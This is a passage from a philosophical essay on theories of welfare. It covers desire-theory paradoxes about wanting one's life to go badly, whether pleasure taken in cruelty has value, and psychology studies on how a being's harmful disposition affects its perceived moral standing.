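Hedonists can handle the self-hater's case most easily, because they ignore what he wants. *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) criticizes this approach. Someone may care more about truth than about happiness, and a hedonist will still insist that happiness is what is good for him. That seems high-handed towards someone who loves truth, but most of us would say something similar to the man in the bar.

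Desire theorists have more to explain. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a simple version of the theory, which counts whatever people actually want for its own sake as good for them. Critics reply that people want plenty of things that are bad for them. For example, a thirsty man may want to drink from a river without knowing that the water is polluted. Heathwood answers that quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, but the illness afterwards will frustrate many more of his desires. A desire theorist can therefore say that his life as a whole goes worse if he drinks.

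Heathwood treats pointless desires differently, such as those of John Rawls's imagined man who wants only to count blades of grass. Heathwood accepts that this life lacks excellence, but denies that it must be going badly for the man. Making him stop would probably harm him. People rank lives by virtue, dignity and achievement as well as by welfare, and Heathwood suspects that the critics are confusing these rankings.

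Heathwood's answer about the penitent, who wants to be badly off, is more ingenious. Being bored involves wanting to do something else, so the man's dreary job constantly frustrates his desires. Fulfilling his desire to be badly off is good for him in itself, but it must count for less than these frustrations, since otherwise he wouldn't be badly off and the desire would go unfulfilled. On Heathwood's account, then, anyone who fulfils a desire to be badly off is still worse off on the whole.

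This works for an agent that wants to be badly off. It works less well for one that wants to suffer, because suffering is a feeling, and desire theorists don't equate a feeling with low welfare. Suppose an agent's desire to suffer has an intensity of 30, and its suffering frustrates other desires with a total intensity of 20. Its net welfare is 30 − 20 = +10, so a simple desire theorist has to say that its torment is good for it.

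Most people will doubt that a being benefits from getting the suffering it aims at, and a desire theorist who follows Mogensen in counting only desires for prospects that appeal to us can partly agree. If the prospect of suffering appeals strongly to the agent, getting it will probably please the agent, which makes it more like the pain-lover. If the agent is driven to suffer but nothing about suffering appeals to it, it is hard to see how success benefits it. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since someone can long for a thing and take no pleasure in getting it. But Heathwood counts a desire as fulfilled only if the person still wants the thing while getting it, which excludes many of these cases.

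### Wanting your life to go badly

Desire theorists face a worse problem with an agent that wants to be badly off, because they may be unable to say whether it gets its wish. In *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, Bradley (2007) imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. He wants an apple, with an intensity of 5, and doesn't get one, which lowers his welfare by 5. He also wants his life to go badly, with an intensity of 10. Does he get the bad life he wants?

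1. Suppose he does. Then he has fulfilled a desire worth +10, and his life comes to 10 − 5 = +5.
2. A life worth +5 is going well, so he hasn't got the bad life he wants after all.
3. Suppose instead that he doesn't get it. Then he has another frustrated desire, worth −10, and his life comes to −10 − 5 = −15.
4. A life worth −15 is going badly, so he has got what he wants after all.

Either answer leads to the other, so his life goes well if and only if it doesn't.

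The loop appears only when the rest of a life is fairly close to neutral. For a desire of intensity 10, the rest must be worth at least −10 and less than +10. If Epimenides had also lost his house and the rest of his life were worth −20, getting his wish would raise the total only to −10. His life would still be bad, so there would be no contradiction. But an agent whose only desire is to be badly off is always in the loop, because the rest of its life is worth 0.

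Simple hedonists avoid the problem. If Epimenides feels wretched, his life is going badly, and wanting it to go badly doesn't make it any better. Objective list theorists may still face the problem. If achievement is on their list, someone could make a project of having a bad life, and succeeding would then improve that life, which could undo the success.

Desire theorists might refuse to count a wish this unworthy. Bradley replies with the example of Jeff, who has done terrible things and wants his own life to go badly out of a sense of justice. We might think better of Jeff for wanting this. Even if we say that he really wants only justice, that desire will produce the same loop.

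They might instead ignore desires about one's own desires. But a smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and it seems good for her when she stops. Ignoring desires about one's whole life doesn't help either. Suppose a man lives for two days. On Tuesday all he wants is for Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday all he wants is for Tuesday to have gone well. If he gets his Tuesday wish, Tuesday went well, so he gets his Wednesday wish too. But then Wednesday goes well, which means he didn't get his Tuesday wish. If he doesn't get his Tuesday wish, Tuesday didn't go well, so he doesn't get his Wednesday wish either. But then Wednesday doesn't go well, which means he did get his Tuesday wish.

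Heathwood thinks that this kind of paradox arises whichever theory of welfare we accept. A man whose only desire is that none of his desires come true gets his wish if and only if he doesn't. Perhaps nobody can have such a desire. Bradley answers that the paradox still counts against the desire theory, because wanting your life to go badly seems possible, and it becomes paradoxical only if we assume that welfare consists in getting what we want, or something similar.

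Skow's repair is more promising. He suggests that we can get what we want to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose that Epimenides' welfare can't fall below −40 or rise above +40. At −40, his wish for a bad life comes fully true and adds 10. At 0 it adds nothing, at +40 it subtracts 10, and in between it varies in proportion. If *W* is his welfare:

*W* = −5 + 10 × (−*W* / 40)

The solution is *W* = −4. His wish to be badly off comes true to a degree of 0.1, which adds 1 to the −5 for the missing apple. He is slightly badly off and his wish is slightly fulfilled, so there is no contradiction.

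This also commits Skow to saying that nobody can have an all-or-nothing desire to be badly off, which would be completely satisfied as soon as welfare dipped below zero. He doubts that we could tell by introspection whether we had one. And it is unclear how to measure degrees of satisfaction in other cases. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01 has nearly got what she wanted, but Skow offers no general rule for how much that adds to her welfare.

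Another way out is to base welfare on what people judge to be good for them. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, agrees that this resolves the Epimenides case, since it is incoherent to judge that something is good for you because it is bad for you. But Davies finds a new paradox. Pythagoras distrusts the number ten, and nine of his judgements about his own good have come true. His tenth and last judgement is that it would be good for him if fewer than ten came true. If this judgement comes true, then ten have come true, so it doesn't; but if it doesn't, only nine have, so it does.

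Skow's approach seems the best option for anyone who wants to keep a desire theory. But the paradox is about how to measure a life's overall welfare, and it gives us no reason to doubt that Epimenides can suffer. If he has a toothache and minds it, he has a claim on our concern, whatever his overall welfare.

### Refusing to help, and stepping in

Kauppinen thinks that everyone has some reason to relieve anyone's suffering if they can, although other reasons may outweigh it. So if the self-hater asks us to make him more miserable, his suffering gives us a reason to relieve it instead.

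His goal of suffering gives us little or no opposing reason to help him achieve it. A hedonist will see nothing in the goal worth promoting, and even a desire theorist needn't help him. Heathwood says that if something would be good for a person, that person has a reason to bring it about, but other people don't necessarily have one. Their reasons depend on what would be good overall, and he thinks this may depend partly on whether someone's welfare comes from something base or pointless.

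Ann's formula gives the same answer if she cares about the self-hater. Suppose he gains 3 from fulfilling his wish and loses 20 from the misery. If Ann gives his welfare a weight of 0.5, she values the outcome at 0.5 × (3 − 20) = −8.5. The more she cares about him, the less she will want to help him suffer. He matters to her partly because he can suffer, and she refuses his request for the same reason.

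The penitent has a better case, because many of us would endorse his goal of making amends, though money might help his victims more than his suffering would. Even so, we could refuse if he asked us to whip him. He can decide what to do with his own life, but that doesn't oblige anyone else to hurt him.

It is harder to say when we may stop people from making themselves suffer. Mogensen's example of the vegan's stew suggests that we can wrong people by overriding their choices even if we don't harm them. If the penitent has thought carefully about his dull job, we can try to talk him out of it, but we shouldn't get him sacked for his own good. The same goes for the poet and her affair.

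The man in the bar is different. Kauppinen observes that people who suffer usually also come to see themselves as inadequate or faulty, so the man's self-loathing may be part of his suffering and not a separate judgment about what he should have. Like Darwall's depressed woman, he may need friends who don't share his view of himself. If he were about to do himself serious harm, they should stop him and get him help, and he might well be grateful later.

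Heathwood is suspicious of the claim that an agent that aims at its own suffering doesn't really want to suffer, which one might use to justify stopping it. He can make sense of an "inauthentic" desire only as one that conflicts with many of the person's other desires. By that test, every agent that aims at its own suffering is suspect, since part of what makes an experience suffering is that the agent wants to escape it. But runners near the end of a marathon badly want to stop, and we don't drag them off the course. It seems to matter more whether the wish survives calm reflection, and whether the person could recover if it turned out to be a mistake.

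An alien self-hater might reflect calmly for centuries, understand exactly what suffering is like, and still want as much of it as possible. A hedonist who cared only about welfare would restrain it if that reduced its suffering. Someone who values autonomy might leave it alone, but refuse to help it hurt itself and offer it a way out whenever it changed its mind. Who is right depends on how much suffering a free choice can excuse, which none of the theories of welfare settles. The choice is easier if the creature can't reflect on its desires. An owner who puts a cone on a dog to stop it chewing its paw raw doesn't worry about disrespecting the dog.

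## Is pleasure taken in hatred or cruelty worth anything?

Malicious pleasure is pleasure taken in another's suffering or misfortune, real or imagined. Unlike a self-hater, who gets little joy from success, a cruel person may enjoy himself enormously. The sadists who wanted suffering in the desert got no pleasure from it because they never learned what happened there. Most real sadists do enjoy the suffering they want, and people feel a milder form of this pleasure when they are glad to see a smug colleague trip on the stairs. Because malicious pleasure usually comes with a victim, it is hard to tell how much we dislike the pleasure itself and how much we dislike what happened to the victim.

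In *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with Williams, the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart considers a sadist who has no victims. He imagines a universe containing only one being with feelings, who wrongly believes that others exist and are in terrible torment, and is delighted by the thought. Smart prefers this universe both to an empty one and to one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to hurt.

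Smart admits that it is hard not to feel repelled by a sadist's pleasure, but he thinks the feeling misleads us. A child who got an electric shock whenever he tasted cheese would come to find the taste disgusting. In the same way, we have come to dislike sadism itself because sadists nearly always do harm. The word "bad" adds to the confusion, because it can mean that we object to the thing itself or to its effects. If a strange law of psychology made every sadist's schemes backfire and do a lot of good, Smart thinks we would feel more kindly towards sadists.

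This may well be how we came to have this feeling, but a similar explanation could explain away Smart's own verdict. Pleasure usually comes from useful things, such as food and company, so perhaps we have just learned to approve of it always, even when it is worth nothing.

Horror films are a better test. We don't much mind people who enjoy them, although they too enjoy imaginary torments. Smart could say this is because we have learned that filmgoers are harmless. But a filmgoer also knows that nobody is getting hurt and would probably run out of the cinema if he found that the screams were real, whereas the deluded sadist would be disappointed to find that his victims were imaginary.

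Smart did not press the point. He thought we have plenty of other reasons to abhor real sadists, so people who disagree about his imaginary sadist will seldom disagree about what to do.

### Delight in what is bad

The philosopher Franz Brentano had taken a different view in *The Origin of Our Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1889). He thought that emotions can be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can, and that something is good if it is correct to love it. He therefore thought that pleasure in something bad is good because it is pleasure and bad because it is an incorrect emotion, and that the badness is greater.

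G. E. Moore was harsher. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he imagines a universe of minds wholly and permanently occupied with cruelty, and he is sure that it would be far worse than no universe at all. He objects to these minds' delight as well as to the pain they enjoy contemplating. If the amount of pain is held fixed, he argues, things get worse as the delight increases, and cruelty is just as odious when the pain is imaginary. He also thinks that enjoying an evil is worse if you know it is evil, or believe it is good, than if you make no judgement about it.

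Brentano and Moore reached these views separately. According to the philosopher Thomas Hurka in *Moore in the Middle* (2014), Moore read Brentano's book only after he had finished his own. That is some evidence that the judgement isn't one man's quirk, though both men may have had the conditioning that Smart describes. More embarrassingly for Moore's argument, he also condemned, on the same grounds, a universe of minds wholly occupied with lust. Many people now would put that verdict down to his upbringing, and they might then wonder whether his verdict on cruelty has the same source.

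Moore could accept that pleasure is good and still hold that taking pleasure in suffering is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains that he thought a thing's value for its own sake depends only on what it is like in itself. If pleasure has such value anywhere, it must have the same value everywhere, including in a torturer. The badness must then belong to a larger whole, pleasure-at-suffering, which is worse than the sum of its parts. Moore called such a whole an "organic unity".

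Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, gives an example in which John is pleased at Mary's pain. His being pleased might be worth +5 by itself, while his being pleased at her pain is worth −10. The combination must then contribute −15. Mary's pain can't account for the difference, because she may not be in pain even though John believes she is. Zimmerman doubts that we need organic unities to explain such cases, but he agrees that malicious pleasure is evil.

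Kant objects to far more than malicious pleasure. In the *Groundwork* (1785), he says that an impartial spectator could never be pleased to see someone with no trace of a good will prosper without interruption. This would apply even to a poisoner whose pleasure came from a harmless hobby like stamp collecting. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant describes a man who likes to torment peaceful people and finally gets a thrashing. The thrashing is bad for the man, but Kant expects everyone to approve of it and think it good in itself, even if nothing comes of it.

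In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. He thinks the first is plainly better, and concludes that pleasure can't be the only good. A hedonist might object that the totals couldn't be equal, because virtuous people would create more pleasure. Ross replies that we can imagine the virtuous people having more diseases, so that the totals match. He also compares two universes with the same totals of pleasure, pain, virtue and vice. In one, the virtuous people are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the other the reverse is true. He thinks the first is better here too.

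| | What stays the same | What differs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The deluded sadist and the mourner** | One mind with one false belief | Delight or sorrow at the torment | Delight is better |
| **Mild and intense cruelty** | The amount of pain | The amount of delight | More delight is worse |
| **Real and imaginary pain** | The delight | Whether anyone is in pain | The cruelty is equally bad |
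| **Kant's spectator** | Unbroken happiness | Whether the happy person has any good will | Without it, there is nothing to approve of |
| **Ross's first pair** | Total pleasure | Virtue or vice | Virtue is better |
| **Ross's second pair** | Total pleasure, pain, virtue and vice | Who gets the pleasure | It is better if the virtuous do |

Only the first three rows are about malicious pleasure. The vicious people in Ross's universes might be cowards and misers who get all their pleasure from good food. So someone could accept both of his verdicts and still think a deluded sadist who has never hurt anyone is better than nothing.

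Ross thought that a pleasure is good unless something prevents it from being good, such as the person not deserving it or the pleasure expressing a bad disposition. He had no such doubts about the pleasures of animals, because animals are neither virtuous nor vicious. So a cat's delight in tormenting a mouse would apparently be good, at least in itself.

### Hurka's theory of love and hatred

Hurka has worked out this tradition in the most detail, chiefly in *Virtue, vice and value* (Hurka 2001). He starts from the claims that pleasure is good and pain is evil. Hiller (2012), in *The Unusual Logic of Hurka's Recursive Account*, gives a simplified version of the four rules that Hurka adds:

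- Loving good: pleasure about something good is good.
- Loving evil: pleasure about something evil is evil.
- Hating good: pain about something good is evil.
- Hating evil: pain about something evil is good.

In the full theory, "loving" something includes wanting it and pursuing it as well as enjoying it. The theory is recursive, which means that its rules also apply to their own results. Suppose that Ben falls off a ladder and his neighbour Dan enjoys it. Ben's pain is evil, so Dan's enjoyment is evil. If a friend of Dan's enjoys watching him gloat, the friend's enjoyment is also evil. If Dan feels ashamed of his enjoyment, his shame is good.

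Hurka thinks that an attitude always has less value than its object. In *Value Theory* (Hurka 2014), he gives the example of compassion. Compassion for someone in pain is good, but having both the pain and the compassion can't be better than having neither. If it could, it might be good to hurt people so that others could feel compassion for them. Virtue can still outweigh smaller goods. If an attitude is worth half as much as its object, someone who pursues 10 units of pleasure for another person gains 5 units of virtue, which is worth more than 1 unit of her own pleasure.

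On this theory, a state can be both good and evil. Compassionate pain is evil as pain but good as a fitting response to someone else's pain. Malicious pleasure is good because it is pleasure, though the attitude is evil. Hiller finds this odd, since we usually think of good and evil as opposite ends of a scale. But Hurka points out that we sometimes hide our troubles from friends to spare them the pain of sympathising, which we would have no reason to do if their sympathy were purely good.

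A stricter view is that malicious pleasure isn't good even as pleasure. In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (1998), Hurka contrasts Moore's view, on which the parts of a whole keep their value, with a view he finds in Korsgaard, on which their value can change. Hurka argued that the stricter view is circular. Suppose Amy enjoys a holiday, Bill envies her and is miserable about it, and Cora enjoys Bill's misery. We can't tell whether Cora's pleasure is good until we know whether Bill's envy is evil, which depends on whether Amy's pleasure is good. So we seem to need the rule about good pleasures before we have finished stating it.

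Hiller's solution is to begin with Amy. Her pleasure is about the beach, not about anyone's pleasure or pain, so we can call it good without applying the other rules. Bill's envy is then evil, and so is Cora's glee. This seems to work, so someone who thinks Cora's glee has nothing good about it can at least say so consistently.

### Dan and the ladder

If Hurka is right that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure but evil as an attitude, we can work out when the good outweighs the evil.

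Value of the malicious pleasure = pleasure − evil of the attitude

If Ben's fall causes him 10 units of pain, the evil of Dan's attitude must be less than 10, although it presumably grows with Dan's enjoyment. The figures below are invented but follow that rule.

| | Dan smirks | Dan laughs | Dan is ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pleasure, as pleasure** | +3 | +8 | +18 |
| **Evil of the attitude** | −6 | −8 | −9 |
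| **Malicious pleasure in total** | −3 | 0 | +9 |
| **Ben's pain** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Everything together** | −13 | −10 | −1 |
| **Everything, if Dan only imagines the fall** | −3 | 0 | +9 |

The malicious pleasure has a positive total whenever the pleasure is greater than the evil of the attitude. Since the evil must stay below 10, the total will be positive by the time the pleasure reaches 10, whatever figures we put in the second row. So a theory that was meant to condemn gloating implies that gloating is good, taken by itself, if the gloater enjoys it enough.

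Moore said the opposite, that more delight always makes things worse. Anyone who agrees with him has to make some concession. One is that pleasure counts for very little as pleasure, which Moore was inclined to think. Another is that enjoying a pain can be a greater evil than the pain itself, but that has an ugly consequence. If Dan's smirk were worth −12 overall, and we could stop it only by letting Ben suffer another 10 units of pain, we ought to let Ben suffer.

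Hurka has a milder remedy. He thinks it plausible that pain is a greater evil than an equally intense pleasure is a good. If pain counts double, Ben's pain is worth −20, the evil of enjoying it can be anything up to 20, and Dan's gloating is certain to come out positive only if his pleasure is twice as intense as Ben's pain. Few people enjoy someone's agony nearly as much as the victim minds it. The awkward cases would mostly be petty, such as a man helpless with laughter at somebody's stubbed toe, and it isn't so shocking that his laughter might be good on balance.

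If Ben never fell and Dan only imagines it, there is no pain of Ben's to count. The last row assumes that Dan's attitude is just as bad as before, as Moore believed. If we measured the attitude against the actual pain instead, its evil could not be more than zero, and Smart would clearly be right. But Smart's sadist imagines much more than one fall. If he believes that there are 1,000 units of torment, the evil of enjoying it could be almost 1,000, and one mind's pleasure would hardly outweigh that. On these assumptions, his universe is probably worse than an empty one, but a universe whose only inhabitant laughs at one imaginary stubbed toe might be better than an empty one.

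The arithmetic treats enjoying something and approving of it as the same attitude. *Conscientious Sadism* (2021) separates the two by imagining a crowd of sadists who are also devout utilitarians. They know that their victim's suffering is bad and would prefer to have the same pleasure without it. Each would accept being tortured himself if his companions' pleasure outweighed his suffering. Under Hurka's rules, their enjoyment is love of evil and their regret is hatred of evil, so each sadist has both a bad and a good attitude towards the same pain.

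Most of us have been in a milder version of this position, for example when we got the giggles because someone slipped at a funeral. We tend to forgive people who do this if they are sorry it happened. Klein distinguished between enjoying a pain and being pleased that one is in pain. Similarly, feeling a thrill at someone's suffering seems less objectionable than being glad that they suffer, and the conscientious sadists are not glad. But if Moore is right that enjoying an evil is worse when you know it is evil, their scruples count against them, which is hard to believe.

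### Pleasures that nobody deserves

Hurka weighs the evil of an attitude against the value of the pleasure. Fred Feldman, a hedonist, would instead adjust the value of the pleasure itself. *Adjusting utility for justice* (Feldman 1995) proposes that a pleasure's value depends on how far the person deserves it as well as on its amount. *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!* (Iain Law 2008) describes a second adjustment, which Feldman set out in 2004, based on whether the thing enjoyed deserves to be enjoyed. Feldman offered it to show how many forms hedonism can take, and he defended it only to a limited extent.

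Adjusting a pleasure's value for whether the person deserves it can give a different result from adjusting for whether its object deserves to be enjoyed. A torturer eating ice cream may not deserve his pleasure, even though ice cream is a perfectly good thing to enjoy. A kind nurse who laughs at a rival's broken leg may deserve a good deal of pleasure, but not pleasure in someone's injury. Smart's sadist enjoys torment, which clearly doesn't deserve to be enjoyed. But he has never harmed anyone, so whether he deserves his happiness depends on whether bad wishes are enough to forfeit it.

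One possible adjustment is to multiply each pleasure by a number that reflects how well its object deserves it. If Ben's fall gets 0.25, Dan's 8 units are worth +2, and his gloating still improves the world a little. If it gets −0.5, those 8 units are worth −4 and the 18 units of ecstasy are worth −9, so more delight is always worse, as Moore thought.

A critic reviewing Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complained that adjustments of this kind abandon hedonism's guiding idea. This seems fair. Hedonism appealed to people partly because it made a life's value depend only on how it feels. To decide which things deserve to please us, we need some other theory of value.

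Irwin Goldstein would not discount a pleasure because of its object. In *Pleasure and pain* (Goldstein 1989), he maintains, against Kant and many others, that all pleasure is good in itself and all pain is bad in itself. He had already defended the goodness of pleasure in his doctoral thesis, *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion* (Goldstein 1979). There he argued that pleasure and pain are opposites because pleasure is by nature good, wanted and sought, and pain is by nature bad, unwanted and avoided. If pleasure is good by nature, then every pleasure has something good about it, even one taken in hatred or cruelty.

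Someone can accept Goldstein's principle and still say that the sadist is a brute, that his victim's pain matters far more than his pleasure, and that we must stop him. Brentano and Hurka also accept that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure. They disagree with Goldstein only if he denies that there is anything else to weigh. He does contradict those who, like Kant, think that some happiness is worth nothing at all.

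Our reactions to pain give Goldstein some support. When a guard burns a sadist's hand to pass the time, most of us think the pain is bad even though the sadist is wicked. But Hiller sees nothing wrong with treating pleasure differently, so that all pain is bad but some pleasure isn't good. Ordinary opinion is probably closer to Hiller's view, since people who would never deny a murderer an anaesthetic don't usually wish him pleasure.

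### Good for the sadist

Some of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish what is good for the sadist from what is good overall. Zimmerman thinks malicious pleasure makes the world worse, other things being equal, but that we can consistently say it makes the person who feels it better off.

Law argues that pleasure taken in cruelty is worth something. In Law's example, three people are near a public torture session. The first is a decent man who is sickened by the sight. The second is a sadist who enjoys it. The third is an equally hardened sadist who would have enjoyed it too, but he walks past without noticing. Law is willing to accept that the decent man is the best off, since more of the good things in life are open to him. But the third man seems worse off than the second, because he has all the disadvantages of being a sadist without the pleasure of watching.

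Several philosophers have denied that the second man gains anything. Robert Adams holds that a good life consists in enjoying what is excellent, and torture isn't excellent. Law replies that people take pleasure in plenty of trivial things. If two people have identical lives, except that one gets a small thrill from throwing a ball of paper into a bin across the room, that one is very slightly better off.

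Geoffrey Scarre argues that nobody can fare well without self-respect, and that self-respect requires respect for others. Law thinks that a racist could have a good deal of self-respect, based on his honesty in business and his kindness to his family. He might be happier still if he respected everybody, but it doesn't follow that he gets nothing out of his cruel pleasures. Others say that sadists hate themselves afterwards. That may be true of some, but they could still have enjoyed the cruelty at the time.

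Law's last argument is less convincing. It says that a sadist's pleasure feels the same as the pleasure of a good book, so calling only one of them beneficial would be arbitrary. Playford (2018), in *No, It Isn't*, objects that Law's account of why pleasure is good is too simple, and many people would reject its premise that only the feeling counts. The lonely man who loved a woman invented by a swindler felt what he would have felt for a real one, but his friends would still have wished him something better.

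The case is harder for Law under Darwall's test of what it makes sense to want for someone we care about. If the second spectator were your son, you might well wish, for his sake, that he had walked past like the third. Law could answer that you really wish he weren't a sadist, and that you want to spare him one more evening of it because you hope he can still change. If he can't, it is less clear what he gains by missing the pleasure. Many parents would still want him to miss it, though perhaps for their own sake.

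Most of the philosophers who condemn malicious pleasure could concede Law's point without changing their view of whether such pleasure makes the world better. Kant practically does concede it when he says that the thrashing is bad for the man who gets it but good in itself. He also says that pain lowers the worth of a person's condition but not the worth of the person. Similarly, a scoundrel's pleasure could raise the worth of his condition but not his worth as a person. Hurka can say that Dan is 8 units happier but the world is no better. Moore is the exception, because he distrusted the idea that something can be good for a person, as opposed to simply good.

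Utilitarians can't make the same concession so easily. Law imagines a superhero who hurts criminals no more than he has to, but enjoys hurting them. In a second world, the same criminals suffer just as much, with the same results, but the hero takes no pleasure in it. If the pleasure is good for the hero and only welfare matters, the world with the sadistic hero is better. Law thinks most people will find this wrong. Utilitarians who count such pleasure as good must also count every torturer's enjoyment in favour of the torture, even if the victim's pain always outweighs it.

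### What a hater could enjoy

An agent motivated only by hatred, like the one the reader asked about in 2018, would mainly feel glad when its neighbours did badly and sorry when they did well. Smart and Goldstein would value this malicious pleasure, Hurka would value it in part, and Moore would call it worse than nothing.

Pain at someone else's good fortune is much harder to defend than pleasure in their suffering, because it is evil both as pain and as an attitude. Moore put hatred, envy and contempt in a separate class from cruelty, as hatred of what is good. He thought that cruelty is just as bad if its object is imaginary, but that hatred is worse if the good thing it is directed at really exists. On this view, an agent that envied imaginary people would be in a slightly less evil state than one that envied its real neighbours.

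Such an agent might sometimes look virtuous by accident. Suppose one hater delights in tormenting a cat, and a second is pained by that delight. The delight is evil, so the second hater's pain looks like hatred of evil, which is good. But the second hater only minds that the first is having fun, and would mind just as much if the first enjoyed stroking the cat. For Hurka, virtue means caring about good and evil things for their own sakes, so the second hater deserves no credit.

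A being that hates its neighbours may also have experiences that don't involve hatred. Hurka distinguishes pleasures that are about something, such as a friend's promotion, from simple pleasures, such as those of taste and touch. The hater's pleasure in the sun on its back is simple, because it isn't about its neighbours or anyone else. Under both Hurka's and Hiller's rules, this pleasure is good, and no evil attitude offsets its value. The example would not change Kant's view, and for Ross the pleasure's value would depend on whether the hater deserved it.

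Whether the hater can feel this pleasure depends on what pleasure is. Hurka describes one view on which pleasantness is a quality we notice in our sensations, so the sun could feel pleasant to the hater even if the hater did nothing to stay in it. Another view is that a pleasure is a sensation someone wants to have for its own sake. Wanting to keep feeling the sun would then be a motive besides hatred, so an agent moved by hatred alone could have no simple pleasures. By the same reasoning, it couldn't mind a burn unless the burn kept it from hurting somebody, and only other people's happiness could make it miserable.

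No human being is this purely hateful. A man who has hated his brother for 30 years can still enjoy his lunch, though he may enjoy it less if he spends it planning revenge. Smart borrows from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle the idea that we enjoy something more the more we want to be doing it and the less we want to be doing anything else.

Suppose we had to lock up a hater to protect its neighbours, and wanted to make its life bearable. We could show it faked films of the neighbours' ruin, which would hurt nobody. Smart would have no objection, and Law would say the films did it some good, but on Moore's view, the more it enjoyed them, the worse things would be. If it can also enjoy warmth or a decent meal, we can give it those without deciding which view is right.

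## How do a being's values affect the concern that people show for it?

Many people would say that a hateful prisoner doesn't deserve a decent meal. Psychologists study this kind of reaction by describing a person, an animal or a machine and asking how wrong it would be to harm it. According to *Experimental Approaches to Moral Standing* (2015), a review of this research, the answers depend mainly on whether the being can suffer, how intelligent or autonomous it is, and what sort of disposition it has. Philosophers often treat suffering and autonomy as grounds for moral status, but few treat a nice disposition as one, even though it seems to matter a great deal to other people.

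### Vicious dogs and unpleasant aliens

*Cruel nature* (Piazza, Landy and Goodwin, 2014) reports four studies of how people judge animals. Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, also titled *Cruel Nature*, describes them as online surveys of Americans. The first used photographs of real animals, both wild and domesticated. The second described an imaginary alien species, whose temperament experimenters can change without changing anything else. The other two were about a stray dog in the participant's neighbourhood.

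People thought that harmful creatures had less moral standing, whether or not they also thought the creatures were stupid or couldn't feel pain. Piazza and colleagues concluded that a creature's harmful disposition matters to people at least as much as its capacity to feel or think.

In the third study, people judged an animal's moral standing by its disposition, not by its ability to act on it. This suggests that a toothless dog that wants to bite people would still lose moral standing, even though it can't hurt them. The fourth study looked at how the dog behaved towards other dogs as well as towards humans, and found that the effect came mainly from concern for human welfare. People therefore seem to respond to what an animal wants, but mainly when it concerns how the animal would treat humans.

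### A mugger, a prankster and a cigarette company

Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza (2016), in *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, found something similar when people judged other people. They told 60 Americans about a man called John. Some read that he mugs people at night and leaves them injured, some that he provides food and shelter, and some only that he works in retail. Everyone then answered five questions about his moral standing on a scale from 1 to 7, such as how wrong it would be to harm him and how much he deserves compassion and fairness. John averaged 4.02 as a mugger, 5.89 as a shop worker and 6.12 as a benefactor.

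Other studies in the series used different villains. The last column below shows how much of the variation in people's answers depended on which description they had read. (Each study also had a third description, which that figure includes.)

| Harmful agent | Standing | Neutral agent | Standing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mugger (60 participants) | 4.02 | A shop worker | 5.89 | 43% |
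| A man who secretly puts very hot sauce in people's hamburgers (90) | 4.46 | A man who sells perfume | 6.03 | 29% |
| A maker of unusually deadly cigarettes (98) | 4.07 | A maker of cigarettes | 4.96 | 8% |
| A man who tries to hijack a bus (84) | 3.94 | A teacher | 6.33 | 35% |

David, the man with the hot sauce, is a vegetarian who enjoys it when meat-eaters suffer. His friends find him witty. In the neutral version he is just as witty, but he avoids meat only because he dislikes the taste. In a third version he volunteers at an animal shelter and annoys his friends by constantly trying to change what they eat. Participants liked this David much less than the perfume seller (3.76 against 5.32), but gave him almost exactly the same standing (6.06).

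Most Americans eat meat, so many participants probably disagreed with the campaigner about something he cares about deeply. They found him irritating but still thought it would be just as wrong to hurt him. David's standing fell only when he wanted people to suffer. This is one small study, but it suggests that people penalise malice but not differences in values.

The campaigning vegetarian is a better test of the role of dislike than another study in the series, in which 96 participants read about a taxi driver who either tortures stray cats and dogs in his basement, delivers meals to the needy or plays the guitar. When Khamitov and colleagues adjusted for how much people liked him, what he did in his spare time made no clear difference to his standing. But ratings of how harmful and how likeable he was had a correlation of −0.90, so adjusting for likeability also removed most of the differences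 in perceived harmfulness.

These scores may not measure moral status. The maker of deadly cigarettes scored about as high as the mugger, and hardly anyone thinks that a company can be wronged in the way a man can. Participants may have been thinking about legal protection, or about how much they would mind if someone robbed the company. Asking how important it would be to protect John if he were in danger could also lead people to think about whom they would rescue first. Someone could sensibly rescue the teacher before the hijacker and still think it wrong to burn the hijacker for fun.

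### Is he worth less, less of a person, or just asking for it?

People might grant a cruel man less moral standing for several reasons. They might think that his bad values make him count for less, or that he has less of a mind and lesser minds count for less. Or they might simply want to see him punished.

Khamitov and colleagues also asked whether each agent seemed capable of planning, remembering, self-restraint and telling right from wrong, among other things. The mugger scored 3.35 on these questions and the shop worker 5.06. The researchers estimated that this lower opinion of the villain's mind accounted for between about a fifth and four fifths of his lower standing, depending on the study. These estimates can't show which judgement came first, since people who already think badly of John may rate his mind lower as a result. A low score is also reasonable on some of the questions.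 A man who mugs people every night does seem to have little self-restraint, and we can say so without doubting that it hurts when somebody hits him.

Whether people think a villain is less able to suffer is a separate question. According to Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's theory of "moral typecasting", we see someone who does great harm or great good as more of an agent and as less able to suffer. Khamitov and colleagues tested the part about agency and found that people saw villains as less capable agents, not more capable. That leaves the part about suffering open. For animals, at least, Piazza and colleagues found that a harmful disposition lowered moral standing regardless of what people thought about the animal's capacity to feel.

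Khamitov and colleagues wanted to separate a low opinion of John's mind from the wish to punish him, so they gave each of 114 people one of four stories in which he mugs someone. He does it either for fun or because he needs money for food, and his victim is either a gang member or the participant's mother.

| Change in the story | Wish for revenge | Opinion of John's mind | John's standing |
|---|---|---|---|
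| He does it for fun instead of for food | No clear change | Falls from 3.79 to 3.26 | Falls from 4.63 to 3.80 |
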